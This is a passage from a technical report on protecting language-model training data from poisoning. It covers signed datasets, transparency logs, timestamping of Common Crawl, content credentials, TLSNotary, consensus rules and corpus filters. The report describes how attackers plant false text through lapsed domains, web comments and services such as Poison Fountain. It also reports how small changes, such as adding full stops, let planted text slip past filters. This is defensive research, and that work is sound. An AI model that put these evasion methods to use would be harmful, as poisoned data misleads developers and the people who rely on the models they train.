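A signature makes this harder, because the intruder would also need the publisher's private key. *Asserting claims* (Cope, 2026) describes how the SFO Museum at San Francisco's airport signs the vector embeddings it publishes, which are long lists of numbers that a model computes from pictures so that software can compare them. People can't spot an altered embedding by looking at it. The website's encrypted connection gives visitors some assurance, but only until the file is on their own computer. The museum therefore publishes a second file with a SHA-256 hash and a signature for every record, along with a program that checks them. It also saved its public keys in the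 Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, so a replacement key on the museum's site would not match the archived one.

A curator acting under pressure, or someone who has stolen the curator's key, could still sign two versions of a list and give one developer the clean version and another the poisoned one. Both signatures would be valid. Carlini and colleagues therefore call for a public log of datasets, modelled on certificate transparency, the system that publicly records the certificates browsers use to identify websites.

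The curator submits the root of each new release to such a transparency log. The log's operator adds it as a leaf to the log's own Merkle tree and regularly publishes a signed root of that tree. Users accept a release only if it comes with a proof that it is in the log. With a few dozen hashes, the operator can also prove that today's tree contains yesterday's tree unchanged, so anyone who monitors the log will notice if an entry disappears. An operator could still show different trees to different people, so users and monitors have to compare the roots they receive. Deciding who would run the log and who would compare the roots is a separate problem.

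Carlini and colleagues propose publicly logging every address, caption and hash in addition to a root, so that outsiders could find wrong captions and expired domains and get them removed. They also propose a similar log of download programs, because otherwise somebody could secretly give selected users a malicious version.

A log lets two developers verify that they hold the same copy of the mite page and that nobody has changed it since the log recorded it. If the dose was already wrong when the crawler copied the page, the proof is still valid and the log has preserved the error. Preserving pages this way can make a bad or unlawful one harder to remove later.

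The log also can't show that the crawler stored what the website sent, because whoever runs the crawler supplies the hash. Even an honestly run crawl has gaps. Common Crawl (2025) acknowledges in an erratum that its crawler truncated items at 1 MiB until March 2025 and has truncated them at 5 MiB since. A truncated page would still get a valid proof, as would a page that a website served only to crawlers.

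### Dating the copies in web archives

Web archives have a similar problem with dates. *Trusted Timestamping of Mementos* (2017), a post by the university web archiving research group WS-DL, says US courts have accepted that an archive can establish that a page existed at a given time. But the same archive supplies both the copy and the date, so a sceptic must trust the archive for both.

An independent timestamp removes some of this doubt. The archive, or anyone else with the page, sends a hash of it to a timestamping authority, which signs the hash together with the current time without seeing the page. Starling Lab says the cost is basically zero, since a user only has to store a few kilobytes of proof.

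The user must trust the authority to keep accurate time and protect its key. *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, notes that timestamps remain valid if the authority that issued them closes in an orderly way, but not if it has to revoke its key because someone stole it. The draft concerns proofs that would remain valid after such events by relying on the Bitcoin blockchain instead.

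A blockchain is a shared ledger whose entries are grouped into blocks, each containing a hash of the previous one. Many unrelated parties keep copies of Bitcoin's ledger, and rewriting an old block would take an enormous amount of computation. A hash that appears in a block must therefore have existed when that block was made. OpenTimestamps, a free system by the programmer Peter Todd, uses a Merkle tree to combine any number of hashes and puts only the root into a Bitcoin transaction. According to Spark's *Bitcoin Timestamp Server*, checking a completed proof requires only the proof, the original file and Bitcoin's block headers, so the check would still work if OpenTimestamps shut down.

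In 2017, OpenTimestamps timestamped about 750 million files from the Internet Archive in a single Bitcoin transaction. Todd's *How OpenTimestamps 'Carbon Dated' (almost) The Entire Internet With One Bitcoin Transaction* offered a searchable database of the proofs, but its title overstates what the project had covered. The Wayback Machine's web pages are the part of the archive that most resembles training data. Digital Journal's *Internet Archive ‘carbon dated’ using Bitcoin technology* reported at the time that the timestamps covered books, films, music, documents and software, but that work on the web pages was unfinished.

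A timestamp proves less than an entry in a public log. Someone can secretly timestamp two versions of a page on the same day and years later present whichever one suits them. In a public log, other people would see both entries. A timestamp is much stronger evidence when it covers one complete public list of an archive's contents, because there is only one version to present.

### Two attempts to fix Common Crawl

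In this section, a snapshot is "verified" if an outsider can check its content against a record that someone other than its supplier has published. Two projects have tried to bring Common Crawl up to this standard.

The first was a partnership with Constellation Network, a blockchain company. Constellation Network (2024) announced it that October, when a subset of the crawl data was live on the company's test network. In a December press release, Constellation Network (2024) announced the launch of a custom blockchain for the crawl and promised "a fully immutable copy of internet history". The following April, Common Crawl described a more modest plan to publish hashes of its crawl data on the blockchain so that anyone could check a copy from any source. It expected delivery later in 2025. Hashes are enough to detect a change, but no one could use them to rebuild the archive's nearly nine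 petabytes if the data were lost.

Something did go live. The podcast producer Genfinity described a launch on Constellation's main network, and the December press release directed readers to the company's public transaction viewer for evidence. But Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, had said in that release that he looked forward to making secure validation part of the crawl's standard distribution, and this does not seem to have happened. None of the posts listed on Common Crawl's blog between July 2025 and the release of the October 2026 crawl announces it. Skrenta (2026) also did not include it among the priorities he set out for the organisation in June, in *Common Crawl Foundation*. On this evidence, the delivery promised for 2025 did not take place, at least not in a form that ordinary users of the crawl would have noticed.

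Outsiders then did much of the job without their own blockchain. Yağmur Şahin and Arthur Edelstein's Project Timestamper announced in *Timestamping a giant record of the Web* (7 October 2026) that it had timestamped all 339 billion page captures that Common Crawl had made in 18 years. The captures total more than 10 petabytes, far too much for a small project to read and hash, but Common Crawl's index already contains a hash of every captured page and groups the entries in blocks of up to 3,000. The project hashed about 134 million of these blocks in a few weeks and submitted the results to OpenTimestamps in one batch.

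To check a page, a user runs one command. The program finds the page's entry in the index, confirms that the index block containing the entry matches the hash that the project timestamped, and compares the stored page with the hash in the entry. In the project's example, the page is Wikipedia's home page as Common Crawl fetched it on 15 September 2026, and the Bitcoin block that holds the timestamp dates from 26 September. The check takes a few seconds and a few hundred kilobytes of data. A proof from a complete Merkle tree over single pages would need only about 1 KB, so the shortcut through the index uses more data, though still a small amount.

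This is the closest thing so far to a verified snapshot of the open web. It lets users check that a stored page matches the hash that Common Crawl's index held on 26 September 2026. Users who download captures from a mirror, such as the experimental one on Hugging Face, can in principle check them without trusting the mirror's host.

The check can reveal only changes made after the timestamp. Wikipedia's home page was timestamped 11 days after it was fetched, and in that time someone with access to the archive could have changed both the page and its index entry. For the oldest captures, the gap is 18 years. If somebody made such a change in 2015, the timestamp now protects the altered version. Crawls made after September will need new timestamps, which Project Timestamper hopes to add in the coming months and years.

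The index has a technical weakness because it uses SHA-1, an older hash function. Since 2017, researchers have been able to construct two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. They still can't find a second file that matches a page somebody else wrote, so an attacker could not swap the beekeeping club's page unnoticed. But an attacker could prepare a harmless and a harmful version of their own page with the same hash, let the crawler collect the harmless one, and exchange them later in the archive or on a mirror. It would be much easier to serve the harmful page to the crawler in the first place. Using SHA-256 hashes would prevent the later exchange.

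A bigger limitation for most developers is that the timestamped hashes don't match the text they train on, which is extracted from the captured pages and then usually filtered and deduplicated by a curator. To check a document in a corpus such as Dolma 3, someone would have to find the original capture, verify it, and run the same extraction software on it to see whether the text matched.

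## Signed pages and content credentials

A log or timestamp protects a page only from the moment somebody records its hash, so users still have to trust the crawler about what the site originally served. If the beekeeping club signed its mite page when it published it, the protection would start at publication. Anyone could check a copy's signature with the club's public key, without having to trust any of the crawlers, mirrors and curators that had handled the copy. This is the strongest reason to sign at the source, whether that is the publisher or the camera that took a picture.

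Signatures also work better than hashes when websites make harmless edits to their images, as they often do. A website that resizes a photograph can sign the new version with the same key, and a user who knows the key can accept both versions. A stranger who has taken over the domain doesn't have that key. If a source turns out to be bad, a developer can find and remove everything that carries its signature, wherever the copies came from.

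In its 2025 guidance, the NSA similarly advises organisations to sign original data, to have anyone who revises it sign the revision, and to use trusted certificate authorities, which vouch for who holds a key. It also recommends content credentials for media "and other data".

### How a content credential works

Content credentials follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Meta. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the basic unit as a manifest, a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI.

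1. The phone writes several statements, called assertions, such as the device model and the time. One of them contains H(x), the hash of the image x, which binds the manifest to the file.
2. The phone hashes each assertion and lists the results in a claim, C = (H(A1), H(A2), …, H(An)).
3. It signs C with its private key and attaches a certificate, in which an issuer vouches for the matching public key.
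4. It stores the assertions, claim, signature and certificate in the image file.

A checking program works backwards from the image to the signature. If someone has changed a pixel, H(x) no longer matches the assertion. If they also changed the assertion, its hash no longer matches the claim, and if they changed the claim too, the signature fails. Finally, the program looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted signers. Without that list, anyone could make a key, label it with a camera maker's name and pass every other test.

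A valid result is fairly modest evidence because it shows that the protected statements have not changed since signing but, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out, can't reveal events that nobody recorded. Signing earlier leaves less time for unrecorded changes, so *Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes that cameras sign each picture at capture, inside protected hardware, with a key tied to the manufacturer's certificate.

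The current standard may not deliver even the modest version. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. One author works at the NSA, whose own guidance recommends content credentials. They found that an attacker can replace the timestamp on a signed file unnoticed, and that approved checking programs sometimes disagree about the same image. The standard also lets a device leave parts of a file out of the hash. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves out the location, so the researchers could change a photograph's recorded location without breaking its signature.

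Certificate expiry is probably a more serious problem for training data. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed a credential check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Training data can be kept for much longer than that, and Common Crawl's archive goes back 18 years. A curator could check credentials at download and publish the results, but users would have to trust the curator. An independent timestamp made while the certificate was valid would be better evidence, if the programs that check credentials accepted it.

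### C2PA's advice on datasets and models

C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies the same method to training data. A dataset in a single file gets one credential containing the file's hash. If the dataset has many files, a top-level credential lists them as "ingredients", and any images among them may have their own credentials. For larger collections, the guidance suggests a simple list of addresses and hashes, with separate credentials for the parts used in training and testing. A model's credential can then identify its training dataset by address and hash.

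Most of this protects a dataset after the curator has finished it. If a curator signs a corpus that contains the mite page, the credential shows that the curator included that version of the page, but the club has signed nothing. The guidance allows signed ingredients but doesn't require them, so a dataset made entirely of unsigned web pages could have a valid credential. That credential would provide about as much assurance as the signed Merkle root of a crawl, but it would be harder to check, because a flat list doesn't allow a short proof that it includes a single page.

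The model credential is more useful. It would give organisations that use a model without seeing its data a signed statement of which dataset the developer claims to have used. If someone later finds poison in a dataset, those organisations could check whether the statement covers that dataset. The signature doesn't prove that the developer trained on the stated dataset and nothing else.

### Why the crawler can't prove what it received

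Most websites already use encryption, but the protocol they use, TLS, does not give the crawler signed pages. When the crawler connects to the club's site, the site proves its identity with a certificate, and its signature is used only to set up the connection. The two sides then agree on shared secret keys, which the site uses to attach a short code to each piece of data so that the crawler can detect changes made in transit.

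The crawler has the same keys as the server, so it could change the data afterwards and calculate a new code that fits, as TLSNotary's *FAQ* explains. If it turned 5 ml into 50 ml, its record of the session would look just as genuine. TLS lets the crawler verify that the page came from the club's domain, but not prove it to anyone else.

### Pages signed by the site

The direct remedy is for the site to sign the page. The club could sign each page once, at publication, and put the signature in the response or in a separate file. RFC 9421, a general internet standard from 2024, defines how to sign web requests and responses. Nobody seems to have published a count of the sites that use it for their pages.

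Signatures add little storage and take little computation to verify. Ed25519, a common signature method, produces 64-byte signatures, so a billion of them would fill 64 GB. Common Crawl's July 2026 crawl averaged about 187 KB of uncompressed content per page, or 187 TB for a billion pages. If one processor core hashes 1 GB per second and checks 10,000 signatures a second, it could verify all billion pages in about 80 hours. The NSA wants organisations to adopt signatures that would resist a quantum computer, and those are larger. With the smallest version of ML-DSA, a US standard for such signatures, a billion signatures would take up 2.4 TB, only about 1.3% of the size of the content.

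Signing pages across the web would require millions of site owners to sign their own. Some designs avoid this by putting a new service between publishers and AI developers to vouch for the content. *Sovereign Context Protocol* (2026), by Panchigar, Rush and Canabarro of the company iSonic, describes a server that attaches a SHA-256 hash, licence terms and a log reference to every response. But a hash isn't a signature, so the user has to ask the server's operator whether it is genuine. The design was tested on about 120 pieces of synthetic content, which doesn't show that it would work for a web crawl.

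### A third party on the connection

Another remedy requires nothing from the website. TLSNotary, an open-source project, adds a third party, the notary, to the crawler's connection. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes the process in four steps. The crawler opens a connection to the site. The crawler and notary jointly carry out the crawler's side of TLS, each holding only part of the secret keys, so neither can complete the session alone. The notary then signs a short commitment to what the site sent. Anyone who receives the page can check it against the notary's signature and the site's certificate.

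The crawler couldn't have forged the page because it never had the whole key during the session. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) explains that the notary doesn't see the content, which matters for proving a bank balance but not for proving what a public page said. The weak point is collusion, since the crawler and the notary can forge any page if they combine their parts of the key.

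The joint calculation needs a lot of data. For its 2025 upgrade, TLSNotary expected the party proving the page to upload about 25 MB per session, plus 10 MB for every KB it sends to the site and 40 KB for every KB it receives. With a 1 KB request and an average page from the July crawl, the total is

25 + 10 + (0.04 × 187) ≈ 42.5 MB per page.

A billion pages would need 42.5 petabytes of traffic, about 227 times the size of the pages themselves. To finish in 19 days, as the July crawl did, the crawler would have to upload more than 200 gigabits per second continuously. At an assumed price of one cent per gigabyte, the traffic would cost about $425,000. Fetching several pages in one session would spread the fixed 25 MB across them, but even without it the total would be 17.5 petabytes.

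In 2026 TLSNotary added a faster alternative, described in *Proxy Mode*. The third party passes the encrypted traffic between crawler and site, and the crawler later proves that the page matches the traffic. The crawler has the full keys in this mode, so the proof is only as reliable as the third party's own connection to the real site. The project describes this guarantee as weaker.

In May, TLSNotary (2026) timed both modes with a 1 KB request and a 2 KB response. The table uses its results over fibre, which were the fastest, and assumes a billion pages in 19 days, with one page per session.

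| Method | Cost per page | Cost for a billion pages | Whose help is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site signs the page | 64 bytes | 64 GB of signatures, 80 core-hours to check | Every website |
| TLSNotary, joint calculation | 42.5 MB, at least 3.6 seconds | 42.5 PB, about 2,200 sessions at a time | An honest notary |
| TLSNotary, proxy | About 1 second | About 600 sessions at a time | An honest proxy with a sound connection |

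The times are probably too low for the joint calculation, because an average page is much larger than 2 KB, but they may be about right for the proxy. TLSNotary (2026) has since tested a faster method for responses that the user reveals in full, as a crawler would, and page size makes little difference to how long it takes. A large crawl could easily run six hundred simultaneous sessions. However, the software is still in alpha, and according to its FAQ it supports only TLS 1.2, so it can't cover sites that require TLS 1.3. No public web crawl seems to use it.

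For public pages, a second organisation could instead fetch each page at about the same time as the crawler and sign the hash of what it received. This is much simpler and requires one more download per page, but it would fail for pages that change with every visit, and a site could send the two visitors different versions. TLSNotary's advantage is that it covers the exact bytes the crawler received.

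### How many images carry credentials

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, has checked the photographs on news sites every month since mid-2026. In its 1 November run, reported in IPTC's *Metawatch*, about 40 of 7,350 images (0.54%) from 477 sites carried content credentials. The share was 0.09% in May, but the list of sites has grown since, so some of the increase may come from the choice of sites.

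In the July results in IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, 15 of 6,845 images had credentials. OpenAI had signed six, IPTC four (all on its own website), Adobe three and Canva two. No camera maker had signed any, nor had any publisher other than IPTC. Thirteen of the 15 passed validation. Of the other two, one had an expired certificate and one had been altered after signing, which typically happens when a delivery network recompresses an image.

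These figures describe the main photograph in recent news articles, so the share for the web as a whole could be higher or lower. IPTC's *About Metawatch* says it is hard to tell from the outside whether a credential is missing because the publisher never embedded any data or because a delivery network removed it. In September, 89.3% of the images had no embedded metadata, not even a photographer's name.

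Cameras and phones that sign pictures are becoming more common. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* cites the Pixel 10 and a professional Sony video camera. But the credential must also remain attached when the file is published. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025), Washington Post reporters posted a signed AI-generated video on eight platforms, and all eight removed the credential.

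A larger test from September 2026 had similar results. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made 17 images and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Fifteen of the files carried some machine-readable sign of their origin. When the researchers downloaded the posts, most of these signs were gone, except for those that OpenAI's and Google's own detection tools could still read. TikTok consistently added its own new credentials. The study has not yet been peer reviewed.

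The platforms had nevertheless put a visible AI label on 36 of the 59 uploads. The label helps viewers but not a crawler that collects the image file, because a platform can read a credential, show the label and then remove the credential from the file. An audit that counts labels is therefore weak evidence of what reaches a dataset.

Some of the loss is easy to prevent. Cloudflare, a large delivery network, now lets customers keep credentials when it resizes their images. Customers have to use a particular product and turn the setting on, although the headline of PetaPixel's *Cloudflare Joins CAI and Enables Content Credentials for 20% of the Internet* (2025) makes the process sound automatic. Invisible watermarks may also help, because they often survive compression. They hold less information than a manifest, but a watermark could point to a copy of the manifest stored elsewhere. Dataset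 builders would also have to change their habits, because download programs commonly resize images, and a credential checked after resizing will not match the image.

Plain text is further behind, although it makes up most of the data for language models. C2PA says in its guidance that a text file can't hold an embedded manifest and recommends a separate "sidecar" file, much like the signature file that the SFO Museum publishes beside its data. A crawler would have to find and fetch the sidecar and keep it with the page. Like the timestamped hashes, the club's signature would stop matching once the curator's software had extracted the text. No survey seems to have counted web pages with credentials for their text.

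### When a stranger buys the domain

Suppose every site signed its pages, and the beekeeping club let its domain name lapse. Someone who buys the domain can get a new certificate within minutes, because certificate authorities normally check only that the applicant controls the domain. The buyer then changes the dose to 50 ml and signs the page. The signature is valid. A TLSNotary proof would also be valid, because the site did serve that page.

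One defense is to keep a history of each site's keys. A curator who lists the club's photograph could record the club's public key beside the address, and users would reject anything with a different signature. This would stop split-view poisoning as well as a hash does, while still accepting the club's own edits. It works less well when keys change for legitimate reasons. A site that plans ahead can use its old key to sign the new one, which the buyer of a lapsed domain can't do. But if a volunteer loses the club's key and makes another, users can't tell the volunteer from a stranger. The history also can't help with a site the crawler has never visited, because there is no earlier key to compare.

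Domain age is an easier clue to check. When a domain name lapses and someone registers it again, the public registration record shows a new creation date. If Common Crawl copied the mite page in 2016 but the domain's creation date is in 2025, the domain has probably changed hands. This check would catch many purchases of the kind Carlini and colleagues studied. It would miss a buyer who gets the name through a private sale or auction before the registry deletes it, because the creation date would stay the same. A rule against young domains would also reject every honest new website, and an attacker could evade it by waiting until the domain was old enough.

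Revocation, the withdrawal of a certificate before it expires, is the usual answer to a stolen key. It does little about a lapsed domain, because the buyer's key is new and not stolen, so the certificate authority has no reason to revoke the certificate. Revocation is currently unreliable even for stolen keys. Golaszewski and colleagues found that C2PA doesn't require checking programs to look for revoked certificates. They describe how Adam Horshack used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025, but months later they found that Adobe's checking tool still showed the signature as valid. Another tool showed it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

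Key history is the best of these replies, and it needs the same kind of public log that could record dataset releases. The key history can show that the publisher has changed, but someone still has to decide whether to trust the new one. A signature can't help if the original owner is the attacker, as with the websites that join Poison Fountain.

### Anonymous and small publishers

If developers accepted only signed material, they would lose nearly everything. In IPTC's July sample, they would have kept 15 of 6,845 images, at least six of them signed by an AI company. The loss would also be uneven. Large organisations have staff who can manage keys, while a beekeeping club may have one volunteer, and nobody will sign the pages of an abandoned website. A dissident may be safe only while no certificate carries their name. Propagandists would have little trouble, since a network that publishes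 millions of articles a year can sign them all with one program.

Supporters of signing can answer part of this. An anonymous blogger can sign with the same key for years, proving that today's post comes from the same person as the earlier ones without revealing a name. Small sites moved to encrypted connections once free certificates and hosting companies made it almost automatic, and hosts could sign pages the same way. The signature would then identify the host, which may know little about the author.

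The list of trusted signers is harder to justify, because whoever keeps it decides whose work counts as trustworthy. A blogger's self-signed certificate won't be on it, and even big companies can be left off. IPTC notes that signers outside its default list are often legitimate and gives Adobe and Canva as examples.

Optional signatures avoid the exclusion but weaken the protection, because an attacker can leave the signature off and the page will look like most of the web. Optional signing still protects sites that are known to sign. If the club has signed every page since 2024, an unsigned mite page from its domain is suspicious, and so is one with an unfamiliar key. To notice either, the user needs a record of which sites sign and since when.

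## Agreement between websites and content screening

Most websites don't sign their pages, and a propagandist can sign millions. A developer could therefore judge a page by its content, regardless of who published it. This requires no keys, certificates or help from website owners, so it covers anonymous blogs and abandoned sites as well as large publishers. It can also catch honest mistakes. If the beekeeping club's secretary types 50 ml instead of 5 ml, the page still passes every hash and signature check, but a program that compares it with other pages about mites could detect that the dose is ten times too high.

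Developers already have many of the tools needed to screen content. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pipeline, which extracts a page's main text, identifies the language, applies quality rules and removes near-duplicates. Removing material before training can also have lasting effects. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained on data without material related to biological threats mostly resisted later training on it, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Planted falsehoods may be harder to filter than a known subject, which software can often recognise by its vocabulary, because a falsehood may use the same words as a true statement.

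NSA and its partners describe decisions about which domains to trust in a raw crawl as ad hoc and insufficient. They advise developers to rely instead on agreement between websites, and to make every effort to filter out malicious and inaccurate material.

### The consensus rule and its price

The agencies took this idea from Carlini and colleagues, who described it in a few sentences and left the details to future work. Let n(x) be the number of independent sites that carry an item x, such as an image with its caption. The developer chooses a threshold k and accepts x only if n(x) ≥ k. With k = 20, a stranger who buys the beekeeping club's lapsed domain and replaces its photograph would need 19 other independent sites to carry the same replacement before the developer accepted it.

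Votes are cheap, though. At an illustrative $10 per domain name, the attacker pays

20 × $10 = $200

for the whole quorum, and the same 20 domains can carry every other false item the attacker wants to plant. A thousand false captions would cost 20 cents each. A million would cost a fiftieth of a cent each, plus hosting.

Raising k doesn't help much. At k = 200, the attacker pays $2,000, which is still little for a serious campaign, but every honest item also needs 200 sites.

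Carlini and colleagues compare the problem to reaching agreement on a blockchain. Anyone can create as many Bitcoin identities as they like, so Bitcoin weights participants by their computation instead of counting identities. A rule that counts websites is open to the same manipulation, because anyone can buy more domain names for $10 each.

### Telling twenty sites from one owner

The rule therefore works only if the developer can establish that the sites are independent, and neither the agencies nor the researchers explain how to do that. A network like Pravda has many sites, so it could pass a check that only counts them.

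A developer could start by counting registered domain names rather than web addresses, because the owner of one domain can create any number of subdomains for free. Blogging services would need an exception, since each subdomain there may have a different author. However, one person can also open many free blogs.

Shared administration is another clue. Several domains registered on the same day, with the same name servers and advertising account, probably have one owner. But registrars often hide owners' names, and a careful attacker can spread the purchases over several months and companies. Meanwhile, thousands of unrelated clubs may use the same cheap host and website template.

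Age is harder to fake, so the developer could give a vote only to sites that appear in crawls from several years ago and whose domains have not changed owners since. Like domain-age checks on signed pages, this would exclude honest new sites, but it would also prevent an attacker from quickly forming a quorum out of empty $10 domains.

The developer could also look for sites that agree suspiciously often. Suppose two domains no longer count separately once they share more than 10 items that hardly any other site carries. Each false item needs 20 domains, which form 190 pairs. A thousand false items need at least

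190 × 1,000 / 10 = 19,000 pairs,

and an attacker needs 196 domains to form that many. The minimum price rises from $200 to $1,960. This is a real improvement, but it also merges the votes of newspapers that subscribe to the same news agency. Merging them may well be correct, because twenty newspapers that print one agency's report supply only one piece of evidence.

None of these tests would stop somebody who posts a claim in the comment sections of twenty unrelated sites. Graf and colleagues found that 3.4% of pages had comments and that 71.9% of comments survived text extraction. At those rates, an attacker would have to try about 20 / (0.034 × 0.719) ≈ 820 pages to get the claim into the extracted text of twenty. The real number is probably higher, because this assumes that every success is on a different site and that live sites accept automated comments. The remedy would be to ignore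 comments when counting how many sites agree, but the extraction software would have to recognise them.

### Copies and near-copies

The consensus rule relies on counting copies, but developers delete duplicates from their training data. The May 2025 sheet recommends using the rule and also recommends deleting duplicates, because they can make a model fit its training data too closely and perform worse on anything new. A developer can do both only by counting the copies before deleting any and storing the count with the copy that remains. The counts would take little space, since a four-byte count for each of the 2.16 billion pages in the October 2026 crawl would fill less than 9 GB. But someone who downloads a corpus after the curator has removed the duplicates can't repeat the count and must rely on the curator's figure or an attestation of it.

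Defining a copy is also hard. Exact hashes would miss resized copies of an image. Perceptual hashes would find them, but if an attacker made a poisoned picture that matched the club's photograph, the picture would receive the votes of every site that carries the original.

Text has the same problem. If somebody copies the club's mite page and changes only the dose, to 50 ml, software that looks for near-duplicates will probably treat the two pages as one document and keep either of them. If it keeps the altered page and the developer counts votes with the same software, every unaltered copy will count as a vote for 50 ml. To avoid this, the program would have to compare claims instead of pages, and recognise that "5 ml per hive" and "a teaspoon for each colony" give the same dose. Carlini and colleagues make the related point that any such rule depends on how the training system processes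 the content and resolves conflicts in it.

### Facts that few sites carry

Some true information appears on only one site. A club's page may be the only source for its meeting times, and a new scientific result first appears on one page. A threshold of 20 sites would remove such material and keep any myth that enough sites repeat. Neither the agencies nor the researchers estimate how much of a crawl would meet the threshold.

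The loss would be worst in languages with few websites. A developer could lower k for those languages, but Graf and colleagues warn that planted text can saturate the web in them more easily.

Developers would do better to treat a lack of agreement as a warning sign than to exclude every page that other sites don't confirm. A developer could keep the club's page, note that no other site confirms its dose, and check medical and chemical instructions more closely than meeting times. This would preserve rare material, but it would also keep false claims that nobody had thought to check.

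### Ways of screening a corpus

Screening methods check documents or their sources for signs of trouble. They differ mainly in which signs they use.

Source lists are the simplest screening method. Dolma 3's pipeline, for instance, removes pages whose addresses are on a blocklist. This works against a known propaganda site but not against the Poison Fountain service, because participating websites fetch its faulty text and serve it to crawlers from their own addresses.

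Rules and quality classifiers do most of the filtering. The rules discard documents that are too short, too repetitive or full of symbols. A quality classifier is a small model that scores each document by its likeness to examples of good text, such as Wikipedia articles or educational pages. In Dolma 3's pipeline, 28.8% of the pages with planted comments passed the general rules, 40.4% of those passed the English-language filter, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality classifier:

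0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055

So the filters removed most of the planted text, but largely because the pages broke general rules or weren't in English.

Anomaly detection, which the agencies recommend, looks for data that differs statistically from the rest. For text, a common measure is perplexity, which shows how badly a language model predicts a passage. For a passage of N tokens w₁ to w_N, it is

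PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. A string of random characters scores far higher than normal prose, so a filter that discards the highest scores will catch it.

Developers can also search for known patterns, such as a trigger phrase from an earlier attack or text laid out as a conversation with a chatbot. This may force attackers to use weaker material. In Graf and colleagues' tests on three pairs of rival companies, planted conversations still raised the largest model's preference for the praised company by an average of 2.6 percentage points after instruction tuning. The same claims without conversation labels had no visible effect. But the gap is small enough to be noise, and a later experiment with a different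 attack found the opposite.

### Tests with planted text

Two tests in 2026 ran planted text through real pretraining filters. The first was the comment experiment. For the second, Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August. Three team members checked a sample of 322 and found false facts, misused programming functions or broken logic in 68% of them.

They then ran the material through public pipelines. StarCoder2's code pipeline passed 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code files from GitHub. The quality classifier of DCLM, an open web corpus, kept 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text but only 11.2% of raw English web pages. Raw pages include a lot of spam, so part of this gap probably arises because the classifier gives higher scores to tidy technical prose, which most of the planted text imitates.

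The same team tested crawler tarpits, programs that trap crawlers in an endless series of generated pages. At first, only 16.4% of one set of tarpit text survived curation. When the researchers added a full stop to the end of each paragraph, 91.9% survived. The text made no more sense than before, so the filter had been responding to punctuation.

Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents in Common Crawl from three poisoning or tarpit addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. One tarpit page was also in FineWeb, a widely used training corpus. These numbers are tiny compared with billions of pages, but the search covered only addresses the researchers knew about.

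Screening works on some planted text. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a quality classifier rated all the planted pretraining texts as low quality. *Winter Soldier* doesn't report a matching false-positive rate, so it's unclear how much ordinary text the same threshold would remove.

Most tests of anomaly detection use other kinds of data, such as the smaller datasets developers use to adjust a finished model. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used perplexity to screen three sets of poisoned test questions, with a false-positive rate of at most 5%. The method found 2.8% of the poison in one set and none in the other two. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) discarded the half of a training set that the model predicted worst. This removed 48% of the poison, about as much as deleting half the set at random would have.

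| Planted material | Screening method | Poison removed | Ordinary material removed | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on web pages | Dolma 3's filters | 94.5% | 92.8% | Graf and colleagues |
| Poison Fountain code | StarCoder2's pipeline | 6.4% | 5.0% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Poison Fountain text | DCLM's classifier | 57.4% | 88.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Test questions (best of three sets) | High perplexity | 2.8% | Up to 5% | *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* |
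| Data for adjusting a model | Worst-predicted half | 48% | About 50% | *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* |

A good detector would remove far more poison than ordinary material, and none of these does.

Perplexity filtering fails partly because the poison can be easier to predict than honest text. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) found that persuasive text planted for AI systems that search the web was more fluent than ordinary users' posts. A filter that removes high-perplexity text would therefore have removed the users' posts and kept the attacker's. Reversing the filter might help in some cases. In the benchmark study, a related score based on prediction errors separated all three poisoned sets from clean data almost perfectly, with the poison scoring lower. But a defender would have to know in advance whether to filter out high or low scores, and the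 researchers calculated the scores after training the model on the poison.

Attackers can adapt too. Developers of open corpora publish their filters, so an attacker can test drafts against them privately, and the full stops show how small the necessary change may be. Filters tend to work best against attacks their designers had in mind. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that filters which caught every example of a standard attack on fine-tuning data caught less than 6% of the examples of a subtler one.

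Even an imperfect filter makes an attack harder. If it removes a share d of the poison that would otherwise get through, the attacker must plant 1/(1 − d) times as much. A filter that catches 90% would raise the estimated number of comment attempts from between 100,000 and 1 million to between 1 million and 10 million, which website owners would be more likely to notice. False positives matter less here than in most security work, because a developer with billions of pages can discard 1% of them unread with little loss.

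The agencies also suggest adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data. This advice is weaker for large models, because *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of documents an attacker needs hardly grows with the dataset.

### Falsehoods that read like ordinary writing

The pipelines in these tests screen documents mainly by form, and a well-written lie has the same form as a well-written true statement. To find the lie, a person or program has to compare the claim with something outside the document.

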